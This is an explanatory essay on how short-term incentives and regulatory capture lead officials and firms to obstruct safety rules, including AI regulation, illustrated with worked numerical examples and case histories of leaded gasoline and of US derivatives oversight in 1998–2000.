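# How officials and firms focused on short-term AI gains can obstruct safety policy

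## Why short-term gains lead officials and firms to resist safety rules

A safety rule usually costs money now and prevents harm later. A factory, for example, pays for a filter this year, but the illnesses the filter prevents would have appeared over decades, in people who will never know it protected them. Anyone who considers only the near-term effects has a reason to oppose the rule, even when society as a whole would gain from it. This habit is usually called short-termism, which means giving little or no weight to costs and benefits that fall after one's own term, contract or planning period.

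Short-term gains led officials and firms to resist safety rules long before artificial intelligence, including rules on leaded gasoline, financial derivatives and aircraft certification. The problem has come up again in the 2020s, as developers and some officials have fought rules for the most capable AI systems. Opposing such a rule is not suspect in itself, since plenty of rules do more harm than good. Obstruction means blocking, weakening or delaying a safety rule through methods that go beyond open argument, such as making false claims, hiding funding or disabling the public body that would find out the facts.

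### A worked example

Suppose a government can impose a safety rule on an industry or leave it unregulated. Without the rule, the industry gains 10 units a year for 20 years from lower compliance costs and faster sales. No accident can happen in the first five years. From year 6 on, the lack of a rule adds a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs 1,000 units. Two percent of 1,000 is 20, so each of the last 15 years brings a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 20.

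Without discounting, skipping the rule gains 50 over the first five years and loses 150 over the next fifteen. Economists normally discount later amounts by a fixed percentage a year, because money in hand can earn a return. At a discount rate r, an amount that falls in year t is divided by (1 + r)^t. At 3%, the early gains are worth about 46 and the later losses about 103, so skipping the rule loses about 57. At 15%, the gains are worth about 33.5 and the losses about 29, so skipping the rule gains about 4. The gains and losses are equal at a rate of roughly 13%.

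An official with four years left in office does not need the formula. The gains over those four years total +40, and the accident comes after the official has left.

Later observers will probably judge this official kindly, too. The chance of no accident in any of the fifteen risky years is 0.98 to the fifteenth power, or about 74%, so a decision that loses 57 on average will look fine to most of them about three times in four. An official who did impose the rule could show what it cost but could never point to an accident it prevented.

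### Five firms against a hundred million people

Patience alone would not fix this, because the gains and losses also fall on different people. Suppose that if a rule failed, five firms would each gain $100 million and 100 million people would each lose $10. The firms would gain $500 million in total and the public would lose $1 billion, so on these numbers the rule should pass.

But each firm can spend millions on lobbyists and still gain far more than it spent, and with only five firms, they can easily notice which one isn't contributing. A member of the public who takes an afternoon to read the bill gives up time worth more than the $10 at stake. She also keeps her $10 if other people do the work, and the same is true for everyone else, so they all wait. If one person in a thousand nevertheless gave the full $10, the public's campaign would have $1 million, while five firms that put in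 5% of their expected gain would have $25 million.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It explains who turns up to argue about a rule, but not which side they will take. Opponents of AI regulation also cite Olson. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a law review article against technology-specific statutes, Dickinson (2026) draws on him to argue that the largest technology companies would end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. The theory also predicts less advocacy than actually occurs. Public-interest groups do exist, often because a foundation or a few strongly motivated people supply the money or effort that most people will not.

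### What voters reward

The four-year official in the example assumes that voters will give no credit for harm avoided. The best-known test of that assumption is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). Healy and Malhotra matched each county's results in the US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there over the three years before each vote. They divided the spending into disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They then used regressions to compare each county with itself over time, after removing the national swing in each election.

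Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although it was far better value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. These are averages over past projects, and the researchers warn that an additional dollar would probably prevent somewhat less damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

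This paper does not quite show that voters cannot see past the next election, though people often cite it as proof. Voters rewarded spending in the last year before the vote about as much as spending over three years, whereas short-sighted voters should favor the last year. They did not reward preparedness projects such as levees, even those that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved the credit doesn't explain the result. They rewarded relief spending only when it went directly to individuals as payments, and not when it paid for work such as clearing debris.

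Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't want prevention. In national surveys, one of them with 2,932 adults, they found that large majorities supported spending more on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and favored hypothetical candidates who pursued it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear less about prevention, which rarely makes news, and cite earlier research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

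Both findings can be true, because surveys record what people want when asked, but people vote on whatever information has reached them. One result from Healy and Malhotra fits this reading. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran a visible, community-based preparedness program called Project Impact. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favorable to them in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties.

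On either account, officials have poor incentives when weighing a safety rule. Latent public support does not help an official win an election if voters don't know what the official did. The two accounts differ on the remedy, and the second is more hopeful because publicity can help if the problem is missing information.

### What managers trade away

The evidence on firms comes from *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), which surveyed financial executives at 401 US companies and interviewed 20 more at length. It found that 78% would give up some economic value to keep reported earnings smooth from one quarter to the next. Most of these sacrifices were small or moderate, and the study considered only legal ones.

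*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), a later paper on the same survey, reports that 80% of the executives said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance if a quarter looked likely to fall short of its earnings target. More than half (55.3%) said they would delay a new project even if that meant losing some value.

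In the survey, the executives also considered a company that pays 12% for its capital and finds a project that returns 16% at no extra risk. On the textbook view, the company should go ahead. They put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the project left the company exactly on the analysts' forecast, but at 59% if it meant missing the forecast by ten cents a share. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one of them explained in an interview.

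Most of these executives thought they were behaving sensibly. Investors punish a missed target severely, so a manager who gives up a little long-term value to avoid the punishment may be choosing the lesser evil. Graham and colleagues concede that the choice might even be optimal as long as markets react as they do. That puts the fault more in the incentives than in the people, so replacing one finance chief with another would change little.

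The study has limits. About one in ten of those approached replied, the answers record what executives believe they would do, and none of the questions concerned safety, though some touched on maintenance. Still, people seldom admit to destroying value when they don't, so vanity probably didn't inflate the 78%. Such sacrifices also tend to go unnoticed, much as disaster preparedness goes uncredited. Graham and colleagues point out that boards of directors approve projects but don't usually see the ones that management turned down.

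### Regulatory capture

Incentives explain why a firm would want to weaken a rule, but whether it succeeds depends on its influence over the people who write the rule. That influence can lead to regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers through a particular mechanism.

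A bad policy that no company sought is a policy failure rather than regulatory capture, and heavy lobbying that leaves a good rule in place is not capture either. Some industry involvement is unavoidable and useful, especially in AI, because regulators need to learn what companies know about their products.

The term "regulatory capture" also has an older, narrower sense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, and in the classic version established firms support strict rules, such as licensing, to keep out new competitors. Most commentators on AI still use the term this way, but the broader definition also covers companies that lobby for weaker rules or none. Two people can therefore accuse the same company of capture when one means that it wants stricter rules and the other means that it wants weaker ones. Wei and colleagues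 add that some corporate complaints about capture look self-serving.

The first condition is harder to apply, because calling an outcome captured depends on a prior judgment about what the public interest required, and people disagree about the goals of AI regulation. It seems best to call a policy captured only after looking at both the outcome and the mechanism. Most of the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think US policy had yet been captured. Capture can occur in the text of a rule, in its enforcement or in the design of the regulating institutions, so even a strict law can be captured if nobody is there to enforce it.

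Wei and colleagues sort the mechanisms by whether they act on policymakers directly or through somebody else. There are four direct channels:

- Personal engagement is taking part in the formal process. It includes ordinary advocacy, such as meetings and testimony, and also the use of procedure to slow a rule down.
- Incentives are what a policymaker stands to gain or lose personally. Donations belong here, and so does the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industry they oversaw. Bribes and private threats belong here in principle, though the authors consider them less relevant in the United States.
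- Information capture is influence gained by controlling or flooding the information on which policymakers depend. A company can set the agenda, choose which findings to release, or send an agency more material than its staff can read.
- Shared culture works through common backgrounds, friendships and the prestige of the industry's leading figures. It is the hardest to pin down, because nobody needs to plan it. An official may simply find the people from the successful company more convincing.

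Firms can influence policy indirectly through academics and think tanks, the media, private standard-setters and the general public. Paying for research or advertising counts as capture only if the professors or voters it influences then move policy in a harmful direction. This makes indirect influence much harder to prove, because each step needs its own evidence.

Information deserves the closest attention of all these channels, as the worked example shows. At a 3% discount rate, the rule is worth having only if the yearly chance of an accident is above about 1.4%. The true chance in the example was 2%. A company could defeat the rule by lowering the accepted estimate from 2% to 1%, without convincing anyone that its product was harmless. An honest, patient official would then reject the rule on the merits.

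### Three explanations for the same vote

An official or executive who opposes a safety rule may not see the risk, may see it but not bear it, or may sincerely judge that the rule would do harm. These three cases look alike from the outside. In the example, they correspond to different mistakes or to no mistake. The table shows the value each person would calculate for skipping the rule.

| Who does the sum | What changes | Net value of skipping the rule |
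|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 20 years, 3% discount rate | −57 |
| An impatient investor | 20 years, 15% discount rate | +4 |
| An official with four years left | counts years 1 to 4 only, undiscounted | +40 |
| Someone who does not see the risk | chance of an accident set to zero, 3% rate | +149 |
| A firm whose liability stops at 200 | bears a fifth of the damage, 3% rate | +108 |
| A sincere skeptic | puts the yearly chance at 1%, 3% rate | +46 |

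The official and the firm with limited liability both see the risk but don't bear it, because the harm comes after the official's term ends and the firm's share of it falls on other people. A longer planning horizon would correct the official's behavior but not the firm's, since the firm would skip the rule even if it were as patient as society. Better evidence about the risk might persuade the person who doesn't see it, but it wouldn't change the behavior of the official or the firm, who already know.

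Some people oppose the rule out of sincere skepticism rather than for short-term gain. Someone who believes the yearly chance is 1% is right, given that belief, to oppose the rule, and nobody can tell 1% from 2% with much confidence when a technology is new. A skeptic may also accept the 2% figure but doubt that the rule would reduce it.

Dickinson makes the fullest case of this kind. He argues that new technologies from the printing press onward have set off the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation, and that the resulting laws have often aged badly. In his view, legislators guess because they cannot gather the detailed, changing knowledge that a good technical rule requires, and the guesses stay in place because agencies find their rules so laborious to revise. Large incumbents also cope with the burden better than their rivals. He would rely mostly on existing general law, such as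 liability for harm, contract and criminal law, and let courts extend it case by case.

Some of this is hard to dispute. Even Healy and Malhotra, who think governments prepare too little for natural disasters, suggest that voters may have pushed them into focusing too much on airline security after the September 11 attacks. Fear can lead to too much prevention as well as too little. Dickinson's remedy also addresses one of the problems in the table, since a firm that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to take care.

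However, liability solves that problem only up to what the firm can pay. Courts also learn from repeated cases, which works well for harms that are frequent and fairly small. If an accident costs 1,000 and happens once in fifty years, the first lawsuit comes after the accident, against a company that may own only a fifth of what it owes. The sincere case against new rules is therefore strongest for a technology's everyday harms and weakest for rare, very large ones, and the dispute over the most capable AI systems is largely about these rare harms.

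People mix these motives. An executive may doubt the risk partly because doubting it is convenient, and may not realize this.

### Signs of obstruction

Outsiders can rarely see motives, so it is better to examine conduct. Someone who sincerely opposes a rule is still obstructing if they lie about it, but a company that fights the rule with open and honest arguments is not, even if it acts purely out of self-interest. Whether the rule was any good is a separate question, and supporters of a rule can misbehave in the same ways.

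The strongest sign of bad faith is private knowledge that contradicts public claims. If a company's leaders tell legislators that a product is safe while holding internal results that show otherwise, they can't claim that they missed the risk or that they honestly disagree about the facts. This evidence usually comes out through lawsuits, leaks or subpoenas, often years later, so we can conclude little from its absence in a recent dispute. It is also easy to read too much into such evidence. A worried memo from one engineer shows only what that engineer thought, but the case becomes strong when the people who made the public claim had already read the memo.

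Concealed funding is easier to find but is weaker evidence. Audiences sensibly give less weight to an argument when the speaker has a stake in it, and hiding the payer prevents them from doing so. But some donors have ordinary reasons for privacy, such as fear of retaliation. Concealment is stronger evidence when a paid speaker poses as independent, for instance a professor or citizens' group that does not disclose its funder.

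Anyone can identify false statements about what a bill requires, whom it covers or what penalties it sets by reading the bill at the time. Forecasts can't be checked this way. A prediction that a law will drive companies out of the state may turn out wrong without having been a lie. Bills also change as they move through a legislature, so a claim that was true in March can be false by August. A single error therefore proves little, but repeating the claim after a public correction is hard to excuse.

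Attacks on the capacity to investigate are perhaps the most damaging, because they can keep the other signs hidden. They include cutting the budget of the unit that runs the tests, removing its staff, denying it access or forbidding it to collect data. Someone who believes a technology is safe should generally expect an inquiry to confirm it. But there can be legitimate reasons to close an office, such as cost, duplication, poor work or the protection of trade secrets. It is therefore useful to check whether the critics propose another way to find out the facts. Critics who want the same tests done better or by somebody else are arguing about administration, while ending the tests altogether would leave the industry's own estimate of the risk in place.

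## Leaded gasoline and industry control of the health evidence, 1921–1996

Lead was known to be poisonous long before oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline in 1923. They added it because it was a cheap way to make engines run better, and American drivers burned more than six million tons of lead over the next six decades. For about forty of those years, a laboratory funded by the manufacturers produced most of the research on whether the exhaust harmed the public. The officials who might have acted depended on the companies for the facts, so the companies seldom had to fight off regulation.

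### A cheap cure for engine knock

In engines of the early 1920s, some of the fuel in a cylinder ignited at the wrong moment. This problem, called knock, wasted power and made a rattling noise. Compressing the fuel more before burning it gets more work out of each gallon, but it also made knock worse, so a cure could make cars more powerful and efficient.

On December 9, 1921, researchers at a General Motors (GM) laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried tetraethyl lead in a test engine. The engine immediately ran more quietly and produced more power, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*. GM and its partners, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey, were soon selling the fuel as "Ethyl." A 1927 magazine advertisement lists its advantages without using the word "lead."

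In October 1922 a chemist, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the response through government archives. The director of the division that would have done a study objected that it might take a year, and recommended relying on the industry for data. That December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont whether anyone had considered the effects on public health. Thomas Midgley, who had led the GM research, replied that they had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

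GM understood that few people would trust its own tests, so it paid a federal agency, the Bureau of Mines, to run them. Under the agreement of September 1923, the Bureau would keep quiet during the work but could report its final conclusions fairly freely. By June 1924 it had agreed to send all manuscripts to the company for comment and criticism. Two months later the Bureau also granted the new Ethyl Corporation's request for the right of approval, which gave the manufacturer a veto over government research into its own product.

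### The refinery deaths

In late October 1924, five men died at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, in Elizabeth, New Jersey. Another 35 of its 49 workers suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe lead poisoning. A supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. Newspapers then uncovered cases at other plants, including more than 300 poisonings over two years at a DuPont works in Deepwater, New Jersey. The historian William Kovarik puts the death toll among refinery workers at 17 or more in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*.

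New York City, New York State, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth Bayway worker died, the Bureau of Mines reported in its preliminary findings that the exhaust posed no danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, told the Bureau that its report was inadequate.

The *American Journal of Public Health* took the other side in an unsigned editorial that cited reports of "complete safety." Emery Hayhurst, an industrial hygienist on the journal's editorial committee, wrote it while also consulting for Ethyl, which readers had no way of knowing. Rosner (2026) recalls in *Manipulating Science, Manipulating Us* that the journal published what amounted to an apology when he and Markowitz revealed this sixty years later. Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead, so he is not a neutral party, but the letters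 he and Markowitz quote are in public archives.

Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and told them he was taking no chance whatever, although about a year earlier he had taken a long rest in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. His private knowledge contradicted his public statement, but it concerned the pure liquid, not the exhaust. The private letters about the exhaust contain doubts about its safety but no proof of harm. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the fuel for Ethyl, wrote in confidence that he was convinced there was some hazard, though he did not know how large.

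### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales that month, and on May 20 the Surgeon General brought companies, unions and scientists together in Washington. He had no legal power over the product, so the outcome depended on who made the better case.

The industry's case was stronger than its later reputation suggests. Many people believed oil was running short, and more efficient engines would use less of it. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the discovery an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Hayhurst pointed out that leaded gasoline had been on sale for 27 months without any reported poisonings among the public. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, agreed that nothing in the health statistics of large cities would justify a ban.

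The companies were right about fuel economy, at least compared with plain gasoline, but their claim that lead was indispensable was weaker. Kovarik (2005) concludes in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative. Refiners could also reduce knock with alcohol or extra processing, and lead's advantage was that it cost less.

In 1925 nobody could show that exhaust had made a member of the public ill. But 27 months was far too short a test for a poison that accumulates in the body, as critics said at the time. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted a month earlier that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. A doctor who had treated 39 of the Bayway workers reported that some had no symptoms even though tests found lead in their stools. He wanted the fuel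 kept off the market until someone showed it was not poisonous.

Robert Kehoe, a young physician whom GM had hired the year before, answered for the companies. He promised that distribution would stop immediately if anyone could show an actual hazard from handling the fuel or from its exhaust. Until then, he said, mere opinion was no reason to abandon so valuable a material, and people should judge it "solely on the basis of facts." Under what historians call the Kehoe rule, leaded gasoline counted as safe until somebody proved harm, and nobody could enforce Kehoe's promise to stop distribution if they did.

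### How the research passed to the industry

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, paid entirely from public funds, to investigate. In about seven months, the committee examined 252 people, most of them drivers and garage workers in Dayton and Cincinnati. Some of the 252 worked with leaded gasoline and others did not. The drivers had used it for two years, and the study included no children.

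In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline," provided that regulations controlled its sale and use. Its members warned that longer experience might show that even small amounts of lead stored in the body led to chronic disease, and that wider use could create conditions very different from those they had studied. They urged Congress to fund further research under the Surgeon General. Much of the public heard only that leaded gasoline was safe, and sales resumed that year.

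The government never funded the research. Kehoe argued that since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry most concerned, rather than the public, should pay for such extensive studies, under the supervision of the Public Health Service. A company that creates a possible hazard should pay to have it checked, but the industry could have paid for the research without also choosing who did it. A fee on each gallon, paid to a public laboratory, would also have spared taxpayers the expense.

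Robert Kehoe became director of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati while also serving as the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, reports that the lead industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe's 1928 study for Ethyl found no evidence of a hazard to the public. In 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee, with some pride, that most of the research on lead in the general population had come from his laboratory and that the makers and distributors of lead additives had sponsored it.

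### Why the Kehoe rule favors delay

As Nriagu explains, drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, the rule suited Ethyl whether or not lead in exhaust was harmful. It sounds neutral because it requires only facts, but proving harm would take a long time, and the public would bear the risk while sales continued. If the lead was harmless, the company had been right all along.

A seller that controls the research on its product can delay proof of a hazard by decades without faking any results. Suppose the hazard is real and good independent research has a one-in-five chance each year of proving it. Proof would then take five years on average. If the seller runs the research instead, and its choice of whom to examine and which symptoms to count reduces that chance to one in fifty, the average wait becomes fifty years.

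Henderson wanted the opposite rule, under which a company would have to prove a substance harmless before selling it. Each month of research would then cost the company money, so it would want an answer quickly. The lead industry's best reply came in 1975, when a defender named Cole wrote that nobody can be certain a substance is absolutely safe, and that people who demand proof of safety never define what would count as proof. That is true, and a literal version of Henderson's rule would keep many useful products off the market. A company in a hurry might also wrongly declare a substance safe, so independent research is needed under either rule.

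The 1926 committee had proposed a reasonable compromise of allowing sales while continuing to investigate with public money. Given what anyone could prove at the time, its decision to permit the fuel is defensible. The worse mistake was dropping the publicly funded research, because under the Kehoe rule, the people who stood to lose from an answer then largely controlled when it came. Tobacco companies later made a similar demand for ever more proof.

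### Patterson and Needleman

Kehoe's conclusions rested on the idea of a normal level of lead. He held that lead occurs naturally in food, air and the human body, that people generally excrete as much as they take in, and that poisoning begins only above a threshold. For infants and young children he put this at 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. (A microgram is a millionth of a gram.)

In 1965, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, argued that the lead levels considered normal were far above the natural levels that existed before people began to mine and burn lead. He estimated that Americans typically carried at least 100 times the natural amount in their bodies. City air held more than 1 microgram of lead per cubic meter, roughly 2,000 times the natural level of about 0.0005. If he was right, Kehoe had been comparing contaminated people with other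 contaminated people, which can miss a great deal of harm.

After Patterson's measurements, defenders of leaded gasoline could no longer credibly claim that ordinary lead levels were natural. But the measurements did not show that anyone was ill, so defenders could still say that nobody had proved harm at those levels. Patterson suspected that lead below the accepted threshold did damage that doctors couldn't detect or would blame on something else.

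Herbert Stokinger, a senior toxicologist at the Public Health Service and a friend of Kehoe's, sent a letter of complaint to the journal that published Patterson's article. Nriagu treats the letter as purely hostile, but the sentence he quotes from it also credits Patterson with starting a "large and necessary" program of investigation. The Athens Science Observer, a popular science site, reports that Patterson lost many research contracts with ties to the lead industry and that his department chairman came under pressure to fire him. This account is secondhand and deserves some caution.

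The physician Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in children's teeth, which record past exposure that a blood test can miss. In 1979 they reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on psychological tests and in the classroom, although none had obvious lead poisoning. In 1991 two psychologists who had served as expert witnesses for companies in a lead pollution case accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh, where he worked, cleared him of misconduct the following year.

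### The phase-down

By the early 1970s, American gasoline contained more than 270,000 tons of lead a year. In 1970, Congress changed the burden of proof by allowing the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare." The agency proposed limits on lead in 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the official who wrote the proposal had trouble finding scientists willing to support it in public, and that few published studies backed it. Some of the scientists' reluctance may have been honest doubt, but a shortage of independent studies was also to be expected after the industry had paid for most of the research for four decades.

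In November 1973 the EPA announced final limits on lead in gasoline, which would fall in steps from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.6 grams in 1978 (EPA 1973). Protecting health was one reason to remove lead. Another was that lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to install, so the agency had also required oil companies to supply some lead-free gasoline.

Kehoe had promised in 1925 that sales would stop as soon as anyone showed a hazard. When the EPA found a significant risk to city children, Ethyl and other companies sued, arguing that the law required proof of actual harm and proof that lead from gasoline caused it by itself. The second requirement was nearly impossible to meet because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and once lead is in the blood, nobody can separate the damage done by each source.

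Two of three appeals judges nevertheless agreed with the companies that the EPA had to show that gasoline added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The Kehoe rule nearly became law, but the full court reversed them by five votes to four in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority reasoned that to endanger means to threaten harm, as a hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes untouched. The agency could therefore act on a significant risk before anyone proved an injury.

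The strongest evidence on exposure came only after refiners began to use less lead. A national health survey in the late 1970s tested the blood of a large sample of Americans and found that blood lead closely tracked the amount of lead used in gasoline. It rose each summer, when people drove more, and fell over the years as lead use declined. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) concluded in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* that gasoline had supplied about half the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. Experiments that marked gasoline lead with distinctive isotopes produced similar results. Requiring this kind of evidence before the first cut in lead use would have delayed that cut considerably.

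### What the lead was worth

Schwartz and colleagues wrote their analysis for the EPA to support a rule cutting the lead limit from 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.10 by January 1986. They used a computer model of the refining industry to find the cheapest way to make the same fuel with less lead, and estimated the extra cost at $608 million for 1986, in 1983 dollars.

They estimated that the rule would keep 172,000 children below the blood-lead level at which federal guidelines called for follow-up. This would save about $3,500 per child in medical care and remedial schooling, or roughly $600 million in total. That figure excluded damage that treatment could not reverse. Because lead corrodes engines and exhaust systems, the rule would also save $914 million in maintenance. They valued cleaner exhaust at another $222 million and better fuel economy at $187 million. The estimated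 net gain for the year was about $1.3 billion.

New studies also linked lead to high blood pressure in men, and counting this effect would have raised the net gain to $7.2 billion. The agency chose not to rely on this figure because other scientists had not yet had time to review the studies.

On these figures, the savings on maintenance alone exceeded the entire cost of the rule, so leaded gasoline was a poor bargain for the country even without counting the harm to health. An individual driver could still save money by buying it, because the price difference between leaded and unleaded at the pump was three to four times the difference in production cost. Fuel economy, an argument for lead in 1925, had become an argument against it, because the processing that refiners would use in place of lead put more energy into each gallon.

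One objection to removing lead held up for a while. Lead protected the valve seats in some older engines, including those in farm machinery, and track tests suggested that the seats could wear out early without it. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986) reports that the EPA therefore allowed 0.10 grams of lead per gallon, although it estimated that the engines needed only 0.04 to 0.07 grams. The problem may have been smaller than engineers feared, since the US Army had switched many kinds of vehicles to unleaded gasoline in a mid-1970s test and detected no increase in valve trouble.

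The industry tried to reverse the phase-down in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that favored the rules (EDF, 2011). Schwartz (1994) credited the 1985 figures with ending the dispute over cost, which left the two sides arguing mainly about timing. He was assessing his own work, but the rule was adopted. Congress then banned leaded gasoline for motor vehicles from January 1, 1996, and EPA (1996) set a limit of 0.05 grams of lead per gallon to enforce the ban.

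In the best-known modern estimate of the harm, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 points per person. They used national blood surveys and records of leaded gasoline use to estimate each generation's blood lead in early childhood, then applied earlier findings on how IQ falls as blood lead rises. The total includes the effects of lead from paint and other sources, so gasoline caused only part of the loss. The estimate leaves out heart disease and early deaths among adults.

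## How US officials stopped the regulation of financial derivatives, 1998–2000

The US market in financial derivatives avoided regulation in the late 1990s mainly because senior officials protected it, whereas the makers of leaded gasoline had avoided regulation for decades by controlling the research on their product. When one federal agency began to ask whether the derivatives market needed new rules, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked Congress to stop it. None of the three worked for the industry. Congress froze the agency's rulemaking in 1998 and removed most of the market from federal oversight in 2000. In 2008 the government had to rescue the insurance company AIG, which had sold derivatives it could not pay out on.

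### What the contracts do

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. Two parties arrange an over-the-counter derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Born (1998) gave Congress the example of a company that has borrowed at a variable interest rate and worries that rates will rise. The company can arrange a swap with a bank, paying a fixed rate and receiving the variable one.

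Suppose the loan is $100 million and the fixed rate is 6%. If the market rate rises to 8%, the bank pays the company $2 million a year, which covers the increase in its interest bill. If the rate falls to 4%, the company pays the bank $2 million a year. The $100 million is the swap's "notional amount". It never changes hands, so the totals people quote for this market overstate the money at stake. In mid-1997, the main kinds of contract had a notional amount of about $28.7 trillion and an estimated market value of $860 billion, or 3% of that.

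A company that buys a derivative from a bank is protected only if the bank can pay. On an exchange, a clearinghouse takes on the risk that the buyer or seller will default. In a private deal, each party bears that risk itself. Few people worried about this while the economy was growing. Companies got protection against price swings, and dealers' revenue from these contracts reached a record $2.35 billion in the first quarter of 1998. On May 7, 1998, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that the market had expanded during unparalleled prosperity, so nobody would know how vulnerable it was until something tested it, and that "eventually that's going to happen."

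### A small agency asks questions

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and options, which by law generally had to trade on an exchange. In 1993 it exempted customized swaps between large, financially experienced parties, but kept its powers against fraud and manipulation. Orange County, California, later went bankrupt after speculating in derivatives, and the dealer Merrill Lynch eventually agreed to pay it $400 million to settle claims. Congress's audit office counted 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives, and 58% of them reportedly involved concerns about how dealers had sold the contracts.

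Congress held hearings, but legislation failed amid intense lobbying by dealers and opposition from Greenspan, according to *Securitization and Derivatives*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report on the 2008 crisis. Meanwhile, many swaps were becoming standardized, and the 1993 exemption did not cover standardized contracts.

Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, raised the regulation of derivatives with the other regulators in April 1998. Handwritten notes of the meeting appear in the Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the "financial community" was "petrified," and that if Born asked for public comment, the Treasury would announce that her agency had no jurisdiction. He also said he did not disagree with the substance of what the CFTC was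 doing but thought there was a better way to proceed. The notes also record Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan's worry that the market could move to London. Nobody knows who took the notes or how closely they follow the speakers' words.

Born went ahead on May 7 with a concept release, a document in which an agency asks questions before it proposes anything. The CFTC's release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), asked whether to loosen or tighten the 1993 exemptions and invited comment on topics such as clearing, capital, recordkeeping and reporting. It stated that the agency had "no preconceived result in mind." Existing exemptions stayed in force, and any new restriction would need another round of public comment and apply only to future contracts.

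Rubin, Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt responded the same day with a joint statement expressing "grave concerns about this action and its possible consequences" (U.S. Treasury, 1998). They questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and said they were prepared to pursue legislation. Greenspan opposed the inquiry on the same day that he called the market untested.

### The officials' reasons

Their best argument was that the CFTC had cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal. Summers explained the problem in July 1998 (*Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*). Futures had to trade on an exchange, and the CFTC had no power to exempt those based on most individual securities, such as company shares. If swaps on those securities were legally futures, they were illegal, and a party that owed money on one might have been able to refuse to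 pay. For ten years, regulators had avoided deciding whether swaps were futures. In Summers's view, the CFTC reopened the question merely by asking about new rules, because it could regulate swaps only if they were futures.

The legal risk was real, and Born herself told Congress that contracts outside the exemption might be illegal. But Congress could have protected existing contracts while letting the review continue. The bill that Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt sent to Congress on June 5 combined some legal protection for contracts with a year-long study and a temporary ban on new CFTC rules for swaps. Of these three measures, the ban did the least to settle whether the contracts were valid.

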